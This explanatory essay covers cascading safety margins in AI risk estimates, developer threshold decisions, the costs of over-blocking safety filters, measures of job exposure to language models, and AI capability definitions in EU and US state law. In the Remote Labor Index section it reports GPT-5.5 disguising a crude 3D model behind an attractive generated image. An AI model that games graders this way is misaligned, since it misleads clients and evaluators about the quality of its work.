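Risk estimates often multiply several uncertain factors. For misuse, these might be the number of people who try, the chance that each succeeds with the model's help, and the harm each success would do. If a different specialist estimates each factor and adds a margin for caution, the final figure can be far more cautious than any of them intended.

Suppose the three factors are independent and lognormal, so their logarithms are normal, each with a standard deviation of σ. Each specialist reports the 95th percentile, which is 1.645σ above the mean on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the product of the three reported values is 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above the mean on that scale. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3σ ≈ 1.732σ, because a low value of one factor often offsets a high value of another. The product is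 therefore 4.935 / 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

If each of the three specialists reports a figure twice the median, multiplying their figures gives eight times the median of the product. The true 95th percentile of the product is only 3.3 times its median. Multiplying the figures would give that value if each specialist reported roughly the 83rd percentile.

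Under the quantile formula, the 95th percentile is the best figure if underestimating is 19 times as bad as overestimating. The 99.8th percentile is best only if underestimating is about 450 times as bad, a ratio that none of the specialists chose. The effect is weaker when the factors tend to be high or low together, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated. So it is usually better to pass unbiased estimates and their uncertainties along the chain and add one margin at the end.

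Toxicologists have long used margins of this kind. To set a safe dose for people, they traditionally take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals, divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and divide by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If the two factors were independent and lognormal, each with a median of one and a 95th percentile of ten, then 100 would be at about the 99th percentile of their product, and dividing by 26 would be enough to reach the 95th.

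However, the factor of 100 may also have to make up for weaknesses in the animal study. Douglas points out that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal that a chemical causes cancer in an extra 1% of them. Doses in these studies are usually ten times apart, so missing one effect can make the "safe" dose at least ten times too high. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but testing 200 rats for two years already cost about $3 million.

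AI testers have less evidence than toxicologists for setting a margin. Toxicologists can compare how animals and people react to many chemicals, but testers have only a few measurements of how much later elicitation adds to a score. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the gain can be large.

### How developers handle uncertain thresholds

Under the example protocol that METR published with its elicitation guidelines, if the 95% confidence interval for a model's score includes the danger threshold, testers should either rerun all the tasks until it doesn't, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold. In the running example, the interval goes from about 25% to 65%, so the model would count as dangerous if the threshold were 60%. If we read the interval as a statement of probability, its upper end is the 97.5th percentile, which implies that treating a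 dangerous model as safe is 39 times as bad as treating a safe model as dangerous.

METR also recommended adjusting the score for improvements that might follow the test, and setting the first thresholds very conservatively. Part of its reasoning was that a developer that crossed a threshold could often pause and build better tests. A low threshold makes sense when a false alarm is that easy to resolve.

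Anthropic made a precautionary classification of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections, called ASL-3, if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. The threshold here was for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed the protections, but it could no longer rule out that need because the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests.

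The protections were designed to limit the harm from a wrong assessment of the model. Anthropic used classifiers to block a narrow class of weapons-related material, and acknowledged that they might sometimes block legitimate requests. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the model's weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them. The company could relax these measures if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Narrow, reversible safeguards reduce B in the notation above, so it is reasonable to add them at a lower probability of danger.

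OpenAI faced a similar problem the following year. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with restrictions on advanced cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's more recent verdicts depend less on a fixed rule. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not meet the company's next threshold,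 which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It kept the existing biological safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.1.

An overall assessment can include evidence that a single score omits, but outsiders can't easily tell how large a margin it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the next version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold, because without an answer nobody outside the company can calculate how cautious the verdict was.

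Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development at "very low", but METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. By August, according to Axios, Anthropic was less confident about a stronger internal model because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Estimates should include a larger margin when tests stop distinguishing between models, because the uncertainty is greater.

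### What excess caution costs

Caution delays or blocks legitimate uses, as it did with Claude Fable 5's original biology filters. Constantin reports that Anthropic had found the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker significant help. But the filters also caught harmless requests, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting laboratory results and understanding symptoms among the questions that would get through more often after the August update. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff in cybersecurity, acknowledging that a new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

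False alarms are common partly because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches nearly all of those but also stops 5% of the harmless ones. It will stop about 5,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. The filter is worth using only if missing a dangerous request would be more than 5,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That may well be true of a request for help with a biological weapon, but it probably isn't true of one that could lead to a minor fraud.

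Douglas explains that changing the standard of evidence in a given test only trades one kind of error for the other, and that reducing both takes a more accurate test. So the 85% fall in blocked biology requests after the August update could mean that the filter became more accurate or that the company accepted a greater risk of missing dangerous requests. To tell which, we would also need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after the update.

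Warnings can also lose their credibility. An evaluator who warns whenever the probability of danger is at least 10% may be wrong about most of the models she warns about, even if her probabilities are accurate. After repeated false alarms, officials may start to ignore her warnings. Publishing the probability helps, because a model turning out to be safe doesn't discredit an estimate that it had a 10% chance of being dangerous. By contrast, giving every model the verdict "not ruled out" doesn't help anyone decide which models need attention first.

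Cautious estimates are especially misleading in forecasts. Suppose a developer estimates a model's success rate at 45% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a year later estimates its successor's at 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the cautious estimates are 58% and 55%. The best estimate rose by five points, but someone plotting the cautious estimates would think the models were getting worse.

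Averaging doesn't remove the margin either. If a forecaster averages unbiased estimates for 100 tasks, each with an independent error of about 10 points, the errors largely cancel and the average is typically within a point or so of the truth. If every estimate includes the 13-point margin, the average will be about 13 points too high. If a developer publishes the 45% and its standard deviation alongside the 58%, the forecaster can use the unbiased figure and the security official can use the cautious one.

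## Estimates of which jobs are exposed to language models

Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs often start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up under stated assumptions. The best-known estimates come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a version of which appeared in *Science* in 2024. The paper estimates that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. These figures are capability claims, and they depend heavily on the assumptions.

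### The halving rule

Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality. They consider the quality equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. They admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

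The tasks came from O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Raters put each task or work activity into one of three classes:

- **E0, no exposure:** a model wouldn't halve the time, or would lower the quality. Repairing equipment is an example.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone would halve the time, as in translating a text.
- **E2, exposure through software:** a chatbot alone wouldn't halve the time, but additional software built on the model could. An example is searching a company's own documents.

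Raters marked tasks that needed image capabilities separately, and the researchers then counted those as E2.

For E1, the instructions specified a user of average skill at the job and a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. For E2, raters only had to find the additional software "easy to imagine". The instructions put negotiating a contract in E2, for instance, on the grounds that each side could write down its position and have a model resolve the dispute. They included the caveat that many people would first have to agree to work that way.

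### Three measures from the same labels

Let E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks in those classes. Eloundou and colleagues calculated three measures:

- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

If a hypothetical occupation has 20 tasks, with three in E1, nine in E2 and eight in E0, then α is 3/20, or 15%, β is (3 + 4.5)/20, or 37.5%, and ζ is 12/20, or 60%. Two readers who agree on how to classify every task could still call the job 15% or 60% exposed, depending on which measure they use.

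The results for the whole US economy vary even more. These are the figures based mainly on human raters:

| Measure | Software assumed | Average share of an occupation's tasks | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | a chatbot alone | 14% | 3% |
| β | E2 tasks count half | 30% | 19% |
| ζ | all the software raters imagined | 46% | 49% |

The widely quoted 80% and 19% are both β figures. Leaving out the imagined software lowers the 19% to 3%, and counting it in full raises it to 49%. Most of the exposure in the paper therefore came from products that companies had not yet built, or had only begun to sell, by early 2023.

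β is also harder to interpret than the other two. An occupation with half its tasks in E1 and half in E0 has a β of 50%, and so does an occupation with every task in E2. A chatbot could already have helped a lot in the first job in 2023 but could never have helped with the other half. In the second, a chatbot alone would have halved the time on nothing, while the right software would have done so on everything. Someone planning for the following year should have treated these two jobs very differently.

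The labels have also become dated. The instructions' examples of E2 software included tools that summarise documents longer than 2,000 words and tools that find recent facts online. Ordinary chatbots now do both. If six of the nine E2 tasks in the invented occupation moved to E1 for this reason, α would triple to 45%, β would rise to 52.5%, and ζ would stay at 60%. ζ would rise only if models or their software became useful for tasks the raters had put in E0.

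### Raters who had not watched a model do the work

The researchers labelled the activities that clearly required physical work. Annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled most of the rest. An early version of GPT-4 also labelled every task, using slightly different instructions.

People and GPT-4 each put about 15% of tasks in E1, but often not the same ones. They agreed on whether a task belonged there 81% of the time, compared with about 75% if each had picked about 15% of tasks at random. The published figures imply that GPT-4 chose E1 for only about a third of the tasks that people put there. They agreed much more on whether a task had any exposure at all, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.22 for E1.

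These labels can be criticized as opinions about what a model could do, from people who mostly hadn't seen it used on the tasks and didn't do the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues largely accept this and don't treat either set of labels as the truth. They say that good labels would have to come from people who work in each occupation or know it in depth, that their annotators may have misjudged how reliable models are in unfamiliar fields, and that models may perform worse in practice than in theory.

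More recent studies have drawn on the judgment of people who do the work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET. It found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. Workers' evaluations are better evidence than an outsider's guess, but the study included only tasks that a language model could plausibly address, so it can't tell us what share of a whole job is exposed.

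Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates tended to be higher in occupations that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as more exposed, but were lower overall than those ratings. We should expect some of this gap, since doing a task alone is a stricter test than halving the time it takes. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, so the survey is weak evidence about the workforce as a whole.

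### What people already use models for

Another approach is to count the tasks that people bring to a model. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, published in March 2026, introduced a measure called observed exposure. It combines O\*NET, records of how people use Claude, and the β labels. Roughly,

observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight).

A task's weight is zero if the task isn't theoretically feasible or if people use Claude for it too rarely for work. Otherwise, the weight is 1 if Claude does the task with little human involvement (automation) and 0.5 if the person and Claude work on it together (augmentation).

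Suppose the 20 tasks in the invented occupation take equal time, and people often use Claude at work for five of the 12 exposed ones. If three of those uses are automated and two are augmentative, observed exposure is (3 + 1)/20, or 20%.

The two kinds of measure differ widely for real occupations. In computing and mathematics, β is 94% but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have no observed exposure. Anthropic attributes the gap to limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to check the work. One task in the gap is authorising drug refills, which the raters had marked as something a chatbot alone could speed up. Anthropic agreed in principle but had not seen Claude doing it.

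Observed exposure is measured from the records of one company's products, so it misses work done with other companies' models. If every accountant used ChatGPT instead of Claude, their observed exposure in Claude's records could be zero. Use also doesn't prove success, since people may try a model, dislike the result and do the work themselves. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic tried to allow for this by weighting tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job. On that measure, Claude could do large parts of the jobs of data entry keyers and database architects, among others.

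### Grading the finished work

Researchers can also give models real assignments and grade the results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field sees two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

In autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in nearly half of these comparisons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model did so in about 74%. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons) of 1866 and Muse Wonder Full has 1857. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time, so the two are nearly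 level. Elo ratings compare models with each other, so they don't show how often a model's work is as good as a professional's.

OpenAI also found that models did the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but The Decoder notes that this counts only the model's running time and fees. Suppose a report takes a professional seven hours to write and one hour to check. If half of a model's reports are good enough and the professional has to write the others from scratch, the average is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours. That saves 36%, so the task isn't exposed under the halving rule. If three-quarters are good enough, the task is exposed, because the average falls to 2.75 hours, which saves 61% and is about 2.5 times faster than the professional working alone.

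The Remote Labor Index, a harder test, contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In autumn 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of these projects, while models were winning or tying nearly half of the GDPval comparisons.

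The index has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, citing Anthropic's comparisons.

Some of the rise to 15.8% may have come from better elicitation. The testers gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. They also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. A firm could reproduce these generous conditions.

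Scores also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom because its actual 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this.

The index also counts every project equally, although the projects differ a lot in value. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts their total value at over $140,000. Since the median is about $200, the cheaper half can't be worth much more than $24,000, so an agent could score 50% while completing about 17% of the work by value. In practice the share would probably be higher, because longer projects have not been harder for agents than short ones.

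High scores on these tests would not show that AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Employees often have to find out what the task is, who has the relevant files and what their manager really wants.

Epoch AI tested language models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards it applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a small research group and hardly typical of the economy, but other employers could copy its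 method.

### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

All these measures treat a job as a collection of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues concede that "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated" if that is a poor description of how people work. Some tasks depend on others, and some of what makes a person good at a job may not appear on any list of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues' method also gave barbers a reasonably high score, apparently because it ignored how important each task was.

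According to Anthropic's summary of their work, the economists Gans and Goldfarb showed in 2025 that if a job's tasks depend closely on each other, AI might affect employment only once it has reached all of them. Two occupations with 60% exposure could then have very different prospects, depending on what makes up the other 40%.

Many readers also mistake exposure for replacement. Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* describes observed exposure as the "observed probability of a job being replaced by AI", which Anthropic did not estimate. Eloundou and colleagues had also said that their measure doesn't distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, and that a high score doesn't mean AI can fully automate an occupation's tasks.

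An occupation's exposure doesn't show whether employers will need more or fewer workers. If the invented occupation's 20 tasks take equal time, and software halves the time on the 12 exposed ones, the total time falls by 30%, although 60% of the tasks are exposed. Each worker can then produce about 1.43 times as much (1/0.7). If customers want the same amount as before, employers need 30% fewer workers. If lower prices lead customers to buy 43% more, employers need the same number of workers, and if demand grows by more than that, they need to hire.

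The 30% isn't an upper limit, however, because the rule requires a saving of at least half, and a model that does whole tasks without supervision saves nearly all the time they take. Treating exposure as replacement is still a mistake, but it may become a smaller one as agents improve.

### Has exposure predicted employment?

So far, exposure has predicted little about overall employment and somewhat more about young workers.

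Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The test could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so it rules out a white-collar recession in which the exposed group's unemployment doubled from 3% to 6%, but not an effect smaller than about one point.

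Unemployment figures can miss people who never got a first job. 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Some of those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to university. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025, using payroll records, that employment in exposed occupations fell by 6% to 16% for the same age group.

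The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found a similar pattern in records from the payroll company ADP. Differences between more and less exposed occupations were modest overall but noticeable among workers aged 22 to 25. Both can be true because workers in that age group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations and 16% of their jobs had disappeared, total employment would have fallen by about 1.2%.

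How people use AI also seems to matter. Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment trends were correlated with automated use in an occupation but not with augmentative use. β doesn't distinguish between the two. This may be why observed exposure, which gives automation more weight, is weakly related to the US government's job forecasts, while β is unrelated to them. Forecast growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. But this shows only that two predictions roughly agree.

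AI might also affect pay before it affects the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, uses Anthropic's data on 321 occupations. It finds that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The effect was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, and absent among top earners. This is surprising because exposed workers tend to be well paid, so other explanations, such as inflation or changes in minimum wages, are worth ruling out first.

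Companies that use AI heavily may give an early sign of how it will change jobs elsewhere. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as the company used more agents. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic is growing fast, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs, and few other employers have as much access to AI or as much reason to use it.

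None of these comparisons can prove that AI was the cause. Exposed occupations differ from the others in pay, education and how easily people can work from home, so a change in interest rates or a slump in technology companies could affect them differently too.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

A government deciding which training to fund over the next ten years has to consider software that doesn't exist yet, so ζ is more relevant than α or observed use. But the 2023 labels are a poor basis for a plan made now, and the government would do better to have people in each occupation relabel the tasks, assuming today's models and several possible rates of improvement. The Remote Labor Index is useful here mainly for showing how quickly AI capability can change, since a plan based on the 2.5% score from late 2025 would have looked out of date within a year. Extending the trend is also risky,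 because the score can't exceed 100%. Planners should also start from unbiased rather than cautious estimates.

A ζ of 60% is almost irrelevant to a firm deciding how many people to hire next year if nobody sells the software it assumes. Observed use gives some idea of what similar firms already do, but doesn't show whether it saves them money. The firm can learn more by testing current products on a sample of its own work, as Epoch AI did, and counting the time its staff spend checking and correcting the output. If the product saves 20% of their time, the firm still has to decide whether to hire fewer people or take on more work.

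The problem is hardest for someone choosing a career, because a working life may last 40 years and no exposure measure extends that far ahead. The scores also describe the average worker in an occupation, whereas a school leaver needs to know whether anyone will hire a beginner. The payroll data on 22- to 25-year-olds are more useful for that than any exposure score, even though they can't yet show how much of the decline is due to AI. A score ten points higher than that of another office job is not a good reason for a student who would enjoy accounting to give it up, but the student could sensibly ask local firms how many trainees they took on this year and what those trainees now do.

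## Legal definitions that leave the test conditions unstated

Laws on AI models usually need a yes-or-no answer about whether a model falls under their duties, whereas someone planning a career can consult several rough measures and ignore the bad ones. Some of these laws base the answer on what the model can do. If lawmakers don't write the test conditions into the definition of a capability, regulators and companies have to choose them. When a company advertises a capability, regulators can ask what a reasonable buyer would take the claim to mean, but they can't do this for a statutory definition because it has no buyer.

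### "Recorded in the most advanced" models

The European Union's *AI Act* puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These duties, which include assessing and reducing the risk, have applied since August 2025. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

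The definition does not specify who records the capabilities or how much elicitation they do first. Article 51 adds only that the evaluation should be based on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this can matter. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the most advanced model, whether Gemini 4 Argon matches it depends on whether we take each model's score from the adapted scaffold or the standard one:

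| | Astra, adapted (100%) | Astra, standard (70.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Argon, adapted (97.46%) | Argon 2.5 points behind | Argon 27 points ahead |
| Argon, standard (49.8%) | Argon 50 points behind | Argon 20.5 points behind |

Puzzle games are a poor measure of systemic risk, but any test whose scores depend on the scaffold could produce a table like this. A provider that wanted to avoid the duties would compare its own model's score without a scaffold to its rival's best score. Better elicitation of the leading models also raises the score that other models must match, so it could take those models out of the class unless testers put as much effort into eliciting their capabilities.

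The comparison also changes over time. Read literally, the definition would mean that a model no longer had high-impact capabilities once a competitor released a better one, even if the older model was still just as useful to an attacker.

The Commission issued guidelines on these rules in July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, they leave "the most advanced models" deliberately broad because the standard is expected to evolve. A provider that disputes its model's classification has to supply the evidence. The guidelines settle one test condition, since showing that safeguards such as filters reduce the risk is not enough to change the classification.

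A study for the Commission, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes making the comparison more exact by combining scores from a varied set of existing benchmarks. It would use principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the few weighted averages that best capture how the models differ. Regulators could then compare models on one or a few numbers. This would settle which benchmarks count, but the combined number would still depend on the conditions under which each model was tested. If some developers had tuned their scaffolds and others hadn't, part of the resulting difference in scores could be counted as a difference in capability.

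### "Easily modified"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to do so, on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). This wording covers further training, so the order counted an ability that appears after fine-tuning against the original model, whereas Harding and Sharadin would credit it to a new one. The definition also applied to models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards".

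The order did not explain "easily". Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, and that 60% on a test about biological weapons counts as a high level of performance. All the figures here are invented:

| Modification that counts as easy | Score | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| a different prompt | 5% | no |
| an afternoon of fine-tuning, costing $300, to stop refusals | 45% | no |
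| a month of specialist training, costing $1 million | 70% | yes |
| downloading a copy that someone else has retrained | 70% | yes |

Few people would call a month of specialist work easy, but once one group has done it and published the result, anyone can get the same model in a few hours. The verdict could therefore change a year after release without the developer doing anything. The low score in the first row is realistic for a model that refuses to answer, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed.

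The definition also leaves unclear who must be able to make the modification easily. If a company keeps the weights private, an outsider can't retrain the model, but the company's own staff could do it in a day. Counting what the staff could do makes sense if the concern is theft of the weights, but the definition would then cover many models that customers could never modify.

The word "easily" mattered less in practice than it might have, because the order used a simpler rule for its reporting duties. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, those duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications), or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January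 2025.

### The elicitation rules in the EU Code

The most detailed legal guidance on elicitation is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

The Code defines model elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities", along with its tendencies and effects, to measure the full range that people could probably reach. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, such as adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning the model. At a minimum, testers must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and match the context in which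 people are expected to use the model, such as its scaffolds and tools.

Both standards are necessary because a test that meets one may fail the other. Testing a model after fine-tuning it on biology could match what a terrorist group would do, but it wouldn't show how the model would act as an agent with access to a company's email. A test with the company's usual tools could miss what the terrorists would get from the model by fine-tuning it.

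Under the Code, testers should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Their budget should let them find and fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score, which METR would class as spurious failures. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for insufficient elicitation and for improvements after the test.

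The main gap is that signatories write the risk scenarios themselves, so they largely choose which misuse actors to match. The Code describes an attacker much more precisely, but only for the theft of weights and similar threats. Signatories must protect their weights from outsiders roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code gives no comparable description of the money or skill testers should assume a misuse actor has when trying to get dangerous help from the model.

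Some of the Code's exemptions also depend on comparing capabilities. A signatory doesn't need independent external evaluators for a given risk if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, provided the signatory knows enough about it and there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

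Suppose the reference model scores 50% with last year's scaffold and 55% with this year's, while a new model scores 48% and 65%. The new model passes the comparison with last year's scaffold and fails it with this year's. The Code requires signatories to run these benchmarks under its general rules for evaluations, which refer to the elicitation standards, so signatories should probably use the better scaffold. But the exemption would be clearer if it required equal elicitation of both models.

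Another exemption has no stated test. Signatories don't have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is sound, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But a thief could fine-tune the stolen model, and a model that is worse than the downloadable one in default use can be better after fine-tuning.

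The Code mostly tells providers how to test models that the AI Act already covers. It does not specify whose scores or which test conditions determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities.

### California, New York and Illinois

The US Congress has not passed a comparable statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, expands voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models" but does not introduce licensing. Three states have passed laws on the most advanced models, and all of these laws let developers decide how to test for dangerous capabilities.

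The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part.

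The law sets no minimum level of elicitation. The word "elicit" appears only in its definitions of a critical safety incident, which exclude deceptive behaviour that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out. A developer could therefore meet its duty to publish a summary whether it tested the model with a simple prompt or with a month of fine-tuning. The developer can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which might stop it from calling a weak test thorough. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

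SB 53 is more specific about what to compare a model with. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion resembles the comparison group in an uplift study, and its wording suggests giving that group a search engine but not an older model. A developer couldn't dismiss dangerous information from its model just because a rival's model also provides it.

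The definition also excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion seems reasonable for a virus that happened to include a few lines of the model's code, but it is harder to apply to an agent. A scaffold may turn a model that rarely succeeds into one that usually does, and both are necessary for the harm.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a frontier model. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" its thresholds, while California's law requires only one that "describes how" the developer "approaches" them. A developer that gave a threshold but no test conditions would find it harder to defend that as a detailed description, though neither text mentions scaffolds, fine-tuning or computing budgets.

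Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments give New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so it could probably specify test conditions without a new statute.

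Illinois adds an outside audit. Its law, SB 315, requires a framework covering the thresholds developers use to identify dangerous capabilities, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later. From then on, an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models must examine each large developer every year.

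According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor evaluates the developer's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the law. Such an audit can catch a company that promised to fine-tune its models before testing them and then didn't. But a company that promised only to test the shipped product could pass, even though a serious attacker wouldn't be limited to the conditions of that test. The auditor's expertise would help more if the law also required the auditor to assess whether the test conditions suited the risk.

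### Counting operations instead of testing

A threshold based on training compute lets lawmakers decide which models to cover without choosing any test conditions. Developers can work out roughly where they stand before training begins. For many language models, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

If the invented open-weight model has 200 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to this total the computing used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

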